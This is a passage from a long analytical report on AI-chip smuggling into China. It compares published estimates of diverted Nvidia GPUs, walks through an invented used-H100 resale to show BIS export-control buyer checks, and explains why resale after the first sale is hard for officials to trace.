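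For 2025, Epoch AI's model uses a range of 20 to 200 vendors, because fewer reporters had counted them. The central estimate falls to 63 vendors, but the estimated total rises to 280,000 chips. One reason is that the model includes the possibility of much larger vendors from April to July 2025, when the United States had banned sales of the H20 to China. At the estimated pace of the dealer Gate of the Era, one vendor could have sold up to about 30,000 chips a year. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also raise the 2025 total by increasing the estimate of diverted chips.

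The model's resale estimate can count the same chip twice, which pushes the estimate upward. When one vendor in Huaqiangbei buys a chip from another before selling it to a customer, both may include it in the sales they report to a journalist. Epoch AI's correction for chips that bypass vendors can only raise the total, and its description mentions no correction for sales between vendors.

### Averaging the two sides

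The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion-side estimate of 530,000 because its cases include specific quantities from indictments. The weighted average should therefore be below the midpoint of 615,000, but the published median is 660,000.

This comes from averaging the simulated totals instead of the medians. Both distributions contain some very large totals, and averaging one of these with an ordinary total from the other side still gives a large number, which raises the combined median. Treating the two sides as independent lognormal distributions weighted 60 to 40 gives a median of about 663,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million. These are close to the published figures, though the weights are a guess.

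The combined interval is narrower than either side's because the errors partly cancel out, which is justified only to the extent that the two sides are independent. They share some sources, since several mid-sized cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables and the orders in those cases helped set the range for vendor sales. If the errors were fully shared, the same weights would give an interval from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly shared, so the published interval looks somewhat too narrow.

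### How far the three estimates agree

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a median estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but it discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026, so it must have appeared that month or later.

| Period and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
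|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | About 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100e | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

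The estimates differ less in number of chips than in H100 equivalents (H100e) because they are based on different mixes of chip models. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about equal numbers of Blackwell and older chips, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. The main one runs through vendors. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in countries such as Malaysia, buy large quantities of chips directly from server makers and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about 63,000 diverted chips a year.

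Grunewald and Fist gave this cloud-company route a 20% chance of being a major one in 2024. Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed are accused of using a similar route, so 20% may have been too low, although most of the chips in those cases allegedly moved in 2025. However, Grunewald and Fist say their approach probably underestimates how difficult smuggling is, because they looked mainly at how it could succeed.

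They also aren't consistent about how confident they are in their conclusion. In one place they say the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips in 2024, and in another they say this is more likely than not. The weaker wording fits their model better. If their distribution is roughly lognormal, the chance of more than 100,000 chips is about 60%.

CNAS (2023) estimated that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. The same two researchers had put the midpoint for 2024 at 12,500 chips, about one-eleventh of their later median. Most of the increase came from a few news investigations in the summer of 2024, and further reporting could change the estimate again.

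ChinaTalk's median for 2025, for example, rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges because its analyst raised the lower bound on smuggling. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counts each as one H100e, although some were A100s.

ChinaTalk's combined interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, is also probably too wide. Its ends equal the sums of the lower and upper ends of two ranges: the CNAS range for 2024, 17,500 to 780,000, and ChinaTalk's own range for 2025, 176,000 to 565,000. Adding the ranges this way treats both years as extreme in the same direction.

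The three estimates therefore share much of their evidence and don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk takes its figure for one of its two years from CNAS, and Epoch AI takes its vendor numbers from CNAS too. All three rely on the same investigations by The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Information. The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate adds the most independent evidence, but it depends heavily on two companies.

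ChinaTalk put China's total computing power, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100e. A colleague who started from the needs of Chinese AI models got nearly the same number, which ChinaTalk also treated as support for its estimates. But the match is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips are only 16% of the total. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 with Epoch AI's 660,000 would raise the total by 7%, far less than the uncertainty in either method of estimating it.

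Grunewald and Fist's survey of online listings is a better but still rough check. On three Chinese sites, they found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Among the listings on one site that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying these averages to every listing gives 98,400 GPUs on offer in December 2024. But several vendors can advertise the same servers, and Grunewald and Fist expect some listings to be fake.

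### What newer evidence adds

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on vendors or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a comparison from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on H100 servers at the $282,000 per server paid in the Earthmade case, it would account for about 91,000 H100s. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, it would account for about 180,000 H100e.

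One route could thus account for 14% to 27% of Epoch AI's median. The gap makes totals near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval more plausible, although some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips and customs offices often value the same goods differently. It can't be used to test totals near the top, because chips that entered China undeclared or through another country would not appear in it.

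Procurement records capture far fewer chips. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate implies an average of around 140,000 smuggled chips per half-year in 2025. The two figures are compatible because most buyers are private and many tenders don't name the chip, but investigators who use only one kind of record can detect a very small share of the chips.

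Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the largest new allegation, a November 2026 report by The Information that a network involving Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 H100s, H200s and some A100s to China. Reuters could not verify this. Epoch AI's table lists only 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, mostly Blackwells, so the two claims partly concern different hardware.

The 240,000 figure may be too high. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that the $7.5 billion total includes $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed. That is the value of all Megaspeed's known imports, but Nvidia had found most of those GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Unless many of them later disappeared, they should not be counted in a total for China. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* reports that Reuters has also seen 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals, worth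 $13.3 billion, but that they don't show the hardware reached China.

Discovering a scheme raises the detection rate, because the scheme was previously part of the undetected trade. So even if the Megaspeed allegation were entirely true, it would be a mistake to put its 240,000 chips into Epoch AI's formula and still divide by 25%. With about 240,000 H100e for Megaspeed and the middle values for the other cases, the known total would be 376,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 could still be right if the detection rate were 57%, which is within the range it considers.

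### The missing estimate for used chips

None of the three models has an input for a chip's condition, and the alleged cases are too vague about condition to supply one.

Resale-side estimates may count lawfully imported used chips as smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, which leaves up to 17%, or about 29,000 chips, for the A100. A vendor's A100s could easily have come from stock that entered China before October 2022. Removing all the A100s would lower Epoch AI's 2024 figure by about 9,000 H100e, or 6%. The CNAS figure would fall further, because a third of its chips are not H100s or H200s.

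Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk estimates that China lawfully bought about 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, which together equal about 100,000 H100e. If, for illustration, owners resold 5% of them in a year, the used market in China would handle about 16,000 of these chips. The alleged diversions in Epoch AI's table include 466 A100s in total. Some of the lawfully bought chips will have failed by now, but most used A100s sold in China could well have entered the country lawfully.

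Lawful resale outside China may be larger still. In principle, an analyst could estimate it from retirements:

Used chips sold = chips in service × share retired that year × share of those resold

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold, and its *AI Chip Owners* estimates who holds them. These could supply the number of chips in service, but the share retired each year and the share of those resold are missing. For every 100,000 A100s in service, 2,500 would reach the resale market in a year if owners retired 5% and resold half of those, compared with 20,000 if they retired 25% and resold 80% of those.

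Disposal firms could help narrow this range by publishing how many GPUs of each model they collect, resell and scrap. Data from a few large firms might be enough for a useful estimate, if analysts avoided double-counting chips that passed through more than one of them. Until then, analysts have to rely on individual offers. For example, Core 4's cluster had 9,600 A100s, about twenty times as many as all the cases in Epoch AI's table combined.

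For smuggled chips, the first-sale dates of seized goods would be more useful, and serial numbers can help find those dates. After 22 servers with H800s reached a Shanghai company, Bloomberg matched their serial numbers to a sale by Dell to Aperia, a Singapore cloud firm, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Someone familiar with the sale confirmed the match. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

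A long gap between first sale and seizure would suggest that hardware had been used, but wouldn't prove it. Mint reports that in 2024 a US official visited a Malaysian data center owned by Megaspeed and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. A server stored that way could be a year old by its serial number and never have run. Investigators would also have to look for dust, worn connectors and recorded memory errors.

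Malaysia has recently seized enough servers to try this. Customs officers found 72 at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 and 30 in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The authorities have not published the chip models, and the airport's customs director declined to say more about their origin, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

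The October servers had a reported value of about $400,000 each, and the June servers about $180,000. The June figure is near the price of a used eight-GPU H100 server in early 2026, so those servers may have been used. But it could equally reflect cheaper new chips, fewer GPUs per server or a low declared value. The figure is therefore only a reason to check the serial numbers.

Even complete data on the 102 servers would give a weak estimate of the used share. Servers in one shipment probably came from the same source, so the sample is closer to two independent observations than to 102. Customs officers may also catch used goods more or less often than new ones. Analysts would need serial numbers from many unrelated seizures before applying the result to chips that got through customs.

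Customs declarations are a poor basis for estimating how many chips are resold. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the shipments C4ADS found included A100s, the model most likely to be second-hand. But some valuable shipments had no entry for weight, freight or insurance. One company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, about two thirds of the value C4ADS found, so a few wrong entries could greatly change the estimate.

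Online listings would be cheaper to study. Grunewald and Fist published an overview of the listings that had photos, and a researcher could record which sellers described their goods as used. They concluded that smuggled chips were easy to find in "informal and secondhand markets", but didn't measure the chips' condition. They also searched only for the H100 and H200, which few owners would have been replacing in 2024, so a new search should include the A100.

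Their proposed reporting rule would produce better data on lawful sales. Owners would have to tell BIS, listing each serial number, when more than 100 controlled computers changed location or owner within three months and a foreign place or company was involved. A second report for the same serial number would often mean a resale. However, the 100-computer threshold equals 800 GPUs for eight-GPU servers, so a broker with forty old servers would not have to report them. Sales between two American companies within the United States would also go unreported.

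## Checking a buyer and a shipment before a resale

A company selling used GPUs can learn a good deal about a buyer from a company register, a free government list of restricted names and a few direct questions. The checks are the same for used and new chips because the same license rules apply to both. However, the official warning signs are based on diversion schemes that the US government had already found, and the known schemes mostly involved new chips, so it is unclear how well the signs work for used ones.

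The main list is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gives eleven warning signs ("red flags") and seven actions for checking new customers. Nothing seems to have replaced it as of December 2026, but BIS has added to it twice. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that BIS still enforces the license requirement for companies abroad whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The November rule on remote access also requires sellers to find out who rents computing power from their foreign customers.

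Sellers who still use a form from 2025 should update it. The 2025 guidance suggests warning customers about license requirements for three groups of countries, none of which included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

### Which checks the law requires

General Prohibition 10 applies even when the buyer and seller are both in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) quotes the rule, which forbids selling, financing, storing or transporting an item that is to be exported while knowing that someone intends a violation. A sale between two companies in Ohio needs no export license, but the seller breaks this rule if it knows that the buyer plans to ship the servers to China without one. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and BIS warns that sellers may not "self-blind" by avoiding questions so as not to learn the answers.

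Most of the 2025 guidance is advice. Arnold & Porter describe it as an attempt to get companies to check their customers voluntarily, under the threat of more enforcement. Ignoring it can still have legal consequences. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a red flag creates a duty to inquire, so a seller who noticed several and shipped anyway would struggle to claim ignorance.

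National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the November rule doesn't cover a sale between two American companies for use in the United States. The rule does cover the same sale between two Malaysian companies.

| Check | Both companies in the United States | Both companies in one foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the chip | Advice | Necessary to know whether the sale needs a license |
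| Identify the buyer's parent company | Advice | Necessary, because a parent in China or another embargoed country triggers a license requirement |
| Screen names | Necessary for people and companies under Treasury sanctions; otherwise advice | Necessary, because sales to listed companies can need a license |
| Ask who will use the computing power | Advice | Expected for sales to data centers; a refusal to answer counts against the seller |
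| Test the site's power and space | Advice | Advice |
| Tell the buyer that a later change of use may need a license | Advice | A duty for unlicensed sales to data centers |
| Get an end-use statement | Advice | Advice, unless a license or exception requires one |
| Keep records | Advice | A duty, for at least five years |

The five-year period comes from Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers in the five newly added countries do not need the new country-based license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then send BIS a monthly report. The report covers the parties, their parents, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review, but apparently not the serial numbers.

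BIS's May 2026 guidance says that it doesn't require genuine data center operators to stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips. It would be risky for an operator clearing out its H100s to read "disposal" as permission to sell them to anyone, since the guidance exists to confirm that supplying Chinese-headquartered companies requires a license.

### An invented sale of 64 used H100s

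In this invented example, a cloud company in Virginia wants to sell eight servers with a total of 64 used H100s. A trading company in New Jersey, registered in April 2026, offers 30% above the market price and gives a small office as the address where the servers will run.

At the early-2026 price of $150,000 to $180,000 a server, the lot is worth about $1.3 million and the premium is about $400,000. None of BIS's eleven warning signs concerns price, and this offer alone proves little. Published quotes for used H100s vary by much more than 30%, so the trader may simply have an impatient customer.

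A smuggler could also easily afford the premium. In September, Shanghai Metals Market quoted 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in China, which is about $442,000 excluding tax. The smuggler would pay about $215,000 a server, leaving about $227,000 for freight, risk and profit. However, this is only one quote, the server's condition was unstated, and a used server might sell for less.

#### The chips

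Classifying the H100 takes a few minutes because its performance is far above the threshold for controlled chips. The cloud company then knows that the buyer would need a license to send H100s to China, and it can state that requirement in the contract.

#### The buyer and its parent

BIS recommends checking whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the controls began. The trading company was, but so were many honest AI companies. Its one-page website is another warning sign, and so is its line of business, because a general trader has no obvious use for 64 GPUs.

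American company registers often omit owners, so the cloud company asks the trader who owns it. The trader says it belongs to a holding company in Singapore but declines to say who owns the holding company. This refusal is more serious than the incorporation date. BIS lists a customer's refusal to identify its ultimate parent as a warning sign, and Holland & Knight (2026) recommend thorough checks of corporate structure for resellers as well as exporters.

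If the ultimate parent turned out to be Chinese, the trader could still buy the servers for use in New Jersey without an export license. But the cloud company would have a much better reason to ask whether the servers were staying there.

#### The name lists

The Consolidated Screening List combines the restricted-party lists of several US agencies and is free to search. The cloud company should search for the trader, its directors and the holding company, and also the office address, because BIS warns about customers that share an address with a listed party. In this example the search finds nothing, which is weak reassurance about an eight-month-old company that officials may never have heard of.

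A search that finds no match will be even less reassuring if BIS's Affiliates Rule takes effect as planned on 10 January 2027. The rule extends restrictions to unlisted foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. Listed parties' stakes are added together, so two listed companies holding 30% and 20% are enough, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). The rule excludes American companies, so it could cover the Singapore holding company but not the trader in New Jersey.

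BIS has suspended the rule until that date, but it is less certain whether the suspension covers Red Flag 29, its warning sign on ownership. Under Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign company, but doesn't know how much, must find out or apply for a license, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring takes the view in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that this duty applies despite the suspension. Other lawyers may disagree because BIS introduced the warning sign with the suspended rule, but following it is the safer choice.

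#### The site

An eight-GPU H100 server needs roughly 10 kilowatts. The GPUs draw up to 5.6 kilowatts of that, and the processors, fans and other parts use the rest. Eight servers therefore need:

8 × 10 = 80 kilowatts

A standard American office circuit, at 120 volts and 20 amps, can supply about 1.9 kilowatts continuously. The trader's office would need 42 of these circuits to run the servers, not counting cooling, and the servers would give off as much heat as 53 portable heaters. Space is a weaker test than power, because all eight servers would fit in two racks.

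These servers clearly can't run in the office, but this doesn't prove that the trader is a smuggler. A reseller doesn't need its own data center, only a customer that has one. The cloud company should next ask who that customer is.

Suppose the trader then names a data center in Pennsylvania. BIS suggests asking the data center to confirm in writing that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site can run this type of server. The cloud company should look up the data center's phone number itself, because a fraudulent buyer can supply a false number along with a false letter.

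If the data center were in Germany, the cloud company would also have to ask about its customers. National Law Review calculates that the November threshold amounts to 95 H100 servers. Eight servers are about a twelfth of that, but the rule counts all the computing power the site provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries, not just the new shipment. BIS now interprets an older control as applying when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's account of that test mentions no minimum size, so the control could cover a site with only these eight servers.

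BIS's 2025 guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. That is enough power for about 1,000 H100 servers, while the 95 servers at the November threshold need less than one megawatt. A seller that scrutinizes only sites of 10 megawatts or more would miss many smaller ones that the new rule covers.

#### The written record

An end-use statement puts the buyer's answers in writing. BIS suggests that it name the customer, the end user, their parent companies, and the delivery and installation addresses. The customer should state whether it will use the goods, keep them in stock, rent out their computing power or resell them. If it plans to resell, it should name the next customer. It should also promise to follow the export rules and to pass them on to later buyers. A new customer should provide a copy of its business license.

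BIS suggests including a list of the items but doesn't mention serial numbers. The cloud company should add them for all 64 GPUs as well as the eight servers, because a later owner can move GPUs between servers. Nvidia's management software can usually read a serial number from the GPU itself, and the cloud company can save these numbers before it erases the drives.

In the example, the trader signs the statement but leaves the end user blank, saying that its customer wants confidentiality. The cloud company could offer to keep the name secret and deliver the servers straight to the data center. An honest trader might accept this if the contract protected its commission. If the trader refuses and offers a higher price, the cloud company should decline the sale. By then it knows that the stated site cannot be the real destination and that the buyer is hiding both its owner and its customer.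 If it sold anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the company was aware of a high probability of diversion.

### How the checks fail

#### An honest buyer resells a month later

Suppose the cloud company turns the trader down and sells to a robotics company in Michigan, which has a real data center contract and completes the statement truthfully. A month later the robotics company loses its funding and sells the servers to the same trader.

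The cloud company has probably done nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. The same standard should protect an earlier owner. The robotics company now has to check the buyer and the shipment, though it may never have sold a server before.

Katten recommends contracts that prohibit resale and use by companies from restricted countries, with rights to audit the customer and to suspend or terminate the service. These terms suit a data center that rents out computing power by the month. A company that has sold its servers and been paid has no service left to suspend. It would benefit more from a clause that requires notice before any resale or lets it buy the servers back, but a buyer in financial trouble might ignore either.

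Avellar and Grunewald also discuss asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would show whether they still had them. They rate this method as highly effective, but nobody currently uses it to enforce export controls. Removing a module from a working eight-GPU board would be disruptive, and a small seller has little power to insist on it.

#### The broker never sees the goods

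A broker may forward one client's statement to another client without meeting the end user or visiting the warehouse. If the statement is false, the broker's involvement can make it look more trustworthy without adding any evidence.

General Prohibition 10 covers people who finance, transport, forward or service an item, so a broker can violate it without ever owning the servers. But the government has to show that the broker knew of a violation, and a broker who handles only emails may know very little. Katten lists "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the features that can trigger a license requirement even when the data center is in an allied country.

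The practical remedy is for the seller to confirm the sale directly with the end user. If the broker fears losing its commission, a marketplace or escrow agent could hold the seller's and end user's names and release the payment only after the data center confirms the serial numbers on arrival. This would add a few days to the sale, and the confirmation would have to come from someone the broker didn't choose.

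#### The labels are wrong

Serial numbers help only if they belong to the hardware in the box. The relabeled "adapters" in the Hao Global case and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case are alleged examples of the problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that one of the Supermicro defendants also allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. They recommend that the company submit its representatives' credentials in advance and that inspectors check them on arrival, examine stickers for tampering and confirm that the equipment works.

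A marketplace that receives used cards can compare the serial number on each sticker with the one stored in the GPU's memory. A mismatch is a reason to stop the sale and ask for repair records, since a workshop may have replaced a part. This test would catch a swapped sticker, but it can't establish where a GPU is, because a buyer who emails the readings from 64 GPUs would report the same numbers from Shenzhen as from Michigan.

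A shipment's weight and insured value are harder to disguise than its description. Eight H100 servers together weigh about a tonne, and a carrier or customs officer might reasonably question a tonne of "adapters" insured for $1.3 million. Loose cards are light enough to pass as something else, so an officer may have to open the box to identify them.

### What small sellers can afford

Site visits are among the most thorough checks, and BIS calls them a best practice, but resellers fairly object that a business with five employees can't visit every overseas customer. Avellar and Grunewald themselves consider physical inspections too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

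The cost of an inspection is especially hard to bear for small lots. If a reseller earns a 5% margin and an inspection abroad costs $6,000, the inspection takes 9% of the roughly $66,000 margin on the eight servers in the example. It takes 73% of the $8,250 margin on a single server.

Most used sales are probably lawful too, although nobody has counted them, so most buyers who trigger a warning sign are likely to be honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 buyers intend to smuggle the chips, and 8 of those 10 are new companies. If a fifth of the 990 honest buyers, or 198, are also new companies, then only 8 of the 206 new companies, about 4%, are smugglers. A marketplace that rejected every new company would turn away about 25 honest buyers for each smuggler it stopped.

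Combining the signs works much better than using one. Suppose 8 of 206 new buyers are smugglers, and 6 of those 8 refuse to name a site with enough power, as do 4 of the 198 honest buyers. Then 6 of the 10 buyers with both signs are smugglers. These numbers are invented, and the real rates for used GPUs are unknown, but the example suggests that small sellers should ask every buyer the free questions and save expensive checks for buyers whose answers are inconsistent.

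Video inspections cost less than physical visits. The seller, or an auditor working for it, directs someone at the site to walk through it with a camera and show particular racks and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective, but less so than a physical visit, because the host can stage the scene or fake the video with AI. It is probably the most a seller can be expected to do for a $165,000 server. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a system of independent auditors accredited by BIS, which does not exist yet. Under such a system, one audit of a data center could serve every reseller that sells to it.

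The November rule makes the problem harder for small exporters. If a foreign data center won't share enough about how it screens its customers, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. Nvidia can refuse to supply a data center that won't cooperate. But a data center buying eight old servers may not bother to answer a small reseller's questionnaire, since it can buy from someone who doesn't ask. Careful small resellers may therefore stop selling abroad, which would leave more of the foreign trade in used GPUs to less careful ones.

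## Why resale after the first sale is the hardest stage to see

A company can sell a used server to another company inside the United States without telling the government or Nvidia. An official following one particular chip is therefore most likely to lose track of it after the first sale. Most smuggled chips may not change hands this way, though, and the resale trade as a whole may be no harder to observe than a scheme run inside one large company. Most of the evidence concerns new chips, because no published investigation seems to have followed a used one from owner to owner.

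### The paperwork behind one server

In a hypothetical example, a cloud company in Arizona buys a new eight-GPU H100 server in 2023. In the spring of 2026, it sells the server through a broker to an engineering firm in Ohio, which sells it to a company in Germany that December.

Before the first sale, Nvidia supplies the GPU board to a server maker, which often sells the finished server through a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, such as Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and these rarely deal with final customers. A smaller reseller usually sells the server to the cloud company. The server maker can link the server's serial number to its GPUs, but it may not learn who owns the machine until the cloud company registers the warranty.

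The sale to Ohio also produces many records, all of them private. For the sale to Germany, the engineering firm or its freight forwarder has to file the details electronically with the US government before the server leaves, even if the export needs no license. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read these filings, but the public can't.

| Change of hands | Records | Who holds them |
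|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to the server maker | Invoice, GPU serial numbers | Nvidia and the server maker |
| Server maker to the cloud company, through a distributor and a reseller | Invoices, delivery papers, server serial number, warranty registration | Each company has its own part; the server maker has the warranty record |
| None; the cloud company runs the server | Repair requests, and status reports if the owner installs Nvidia's monitoring software | The server maker and Nvidia |
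| Cloud company to the engineering firm | Invoice, payment, test results, data-wiping certificate, delivery papers | Both companies, their banks, the broker, the disposal firm and the carrier |
| Engineering firm to the German company | Invoice, payment, export filing, air waybill, import declaration, perhaps an online listing | Both companies, their banks and the carrier; US agencies have the filing and German customs has the declaration |

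An official can trace this server from either end. The server maker's records lead to the company in Arizona, and the export filing leads to the company in Ohio. No government file connects the two companies, so the official has to ask one for the other's name. If the broker bought and resold the server instead of only arranging the sale, each company may know only the broker. A smuggler in Ohio would file nothing or file false information, leaving the official with only the server maker's records to start from.

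### The argument, claim by claim

The argument that resale is the hardest stage to see rests on five claims:

1. A resale inside the United States requires no export filing.
2. No public register connects serial numbers with owners.
3. Nvidia has no regular contact with later owners.
4. The sellers are many and small.
5. Investigators have to rebuild the chain from payments and shipping papers, long after the chips have moved.

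#### No filing for a domestic resale

Ordinary private resales are hard to see. Bankruptcy sales and government auctions are exceptions because the court or agency usually publishes the result, though without a list of serial numbers.

Some foreign resales now leave a better official record than American ones. A Malaysian company that sells its H100 servers to another Malaysian company now has to get a US license or, if it uses the exception for US-owned buyers, report the sale. If the seller complies with the US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns the names of both companies. BIS receives no record of a resale from Arizona to Ohio.

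#### No register of owners

Nobody keeps a registry of GPUs like the ones American states keep for cars, which list each car by its identification number and record each change of owner. BIS has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but these show what companies have shipped, not what is in a building today. Its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs either, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Data centers authorized under BIS's Data Center Validated End User program are an exception, and must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

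Private records can partly replace a register, as when Bloomberg traced servers in Shanghai to a sale by Dell. But such a match identifies only the first owner. If the Arizona company's server turned up in Shenzhen, investigators would trace its serial number to Arizona. They would then depend on the company to tell them about the sale to Ohio, and a dishonest seller might claim to have lost the invoice.

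Ordinary repairs make serial numbers less reliable too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If that rate held for an eight-GPU server over three years, the chance that at least one of its original GPUs had been replaced would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0045)^24 = about 10%

The factory's list of GPUs would be wrong for about one in ten servers even if no one tried to deceive, so a register would have to record repairs as well as sales.

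#### No contact with the maker

Warranty claims are the most obvious reason for an owner to contact the manufacturer, but the usual three-year warranty has often expired by the time a GPU is resold. Nvidia also offers software that monitors a data center's GPUs, but installing it is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the owner can also disable or remove it.

Nvidia refuses to service or support diverted products, which further reduces its contact with their owners. A repair request would reveal a serial number and probably a location, but an owner who expects a refusal will go to one of the repair shops in Shenzhen instead. Those shops may now know more about the A100s and H100s in China than Nvidia does. Nvidia could still record the requests it rejects, since they can contain serial numbers.

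Location checks could restore some contact. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server then times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

Maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. In practice the time limit has to allow for ordinary network delays, and Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond adds about 100 kilometers to the distance a smuggler could move a chip undetected.

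Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which Nvidia could easily afford. Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports mandatory tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

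Location checks are also particularly weak at resale. A chip can respond to a check only when it is installed and connected to a network, but a server between two owners is usually switched off in a warehouse or on a truck. Later checks might reveal where the server ended up, though only after the sale that an official would have wanted to stop.

#### Many small sellers

Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers of new chips as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. BIS would struggle to visit even a small share of them. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, but that money also has to pay for controls on many other goods.

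The claim is weaker for used chips outside China. Large hardware-disposal firms collect equipment from many data centers, and one reseller, Core 4, advertised 9,600 used A100s in a single listing. BIS could learn a good deal by asking ten such firms for their sales records. It would still miss direct sales by owners and resales by dealers who buy from the disposal firms.

#### Rebuilding the chain afterwards

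Investigators pieced together the Earthmade and ALX Solutions cases months or years after the shipments, though a tip exposed the Hao Global warehouses while goods were still there.

Singapore's investigation of server exports shows how slow the work can be, but it also weakens the argument that resale is the hardest stage to see. Police began in February 2025 by examining possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The companies under investigation had exported the servers to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers were then sent elsewhere. To find out, police needed records from the countries the servers came from and ended up in.

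The police also wanted information about the American server maker Supermicro. The ministry complains that the company provided limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 have produced little. The two governments were also slow to share information. The United States had been investigating the cloud company Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore learned of the US interest only when BIS carried out a check there in June 2025.

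These delays involved servers that were apparently new when companies bought and exported them, so slow reconstruction is a problem for the whole trade, not just resale. The claims about filings, registers and contact with the maker better support the argument that resale is the hardest stage to see, because first sales normally leave at least some of those records.

### Sellers who advertise are easier to find

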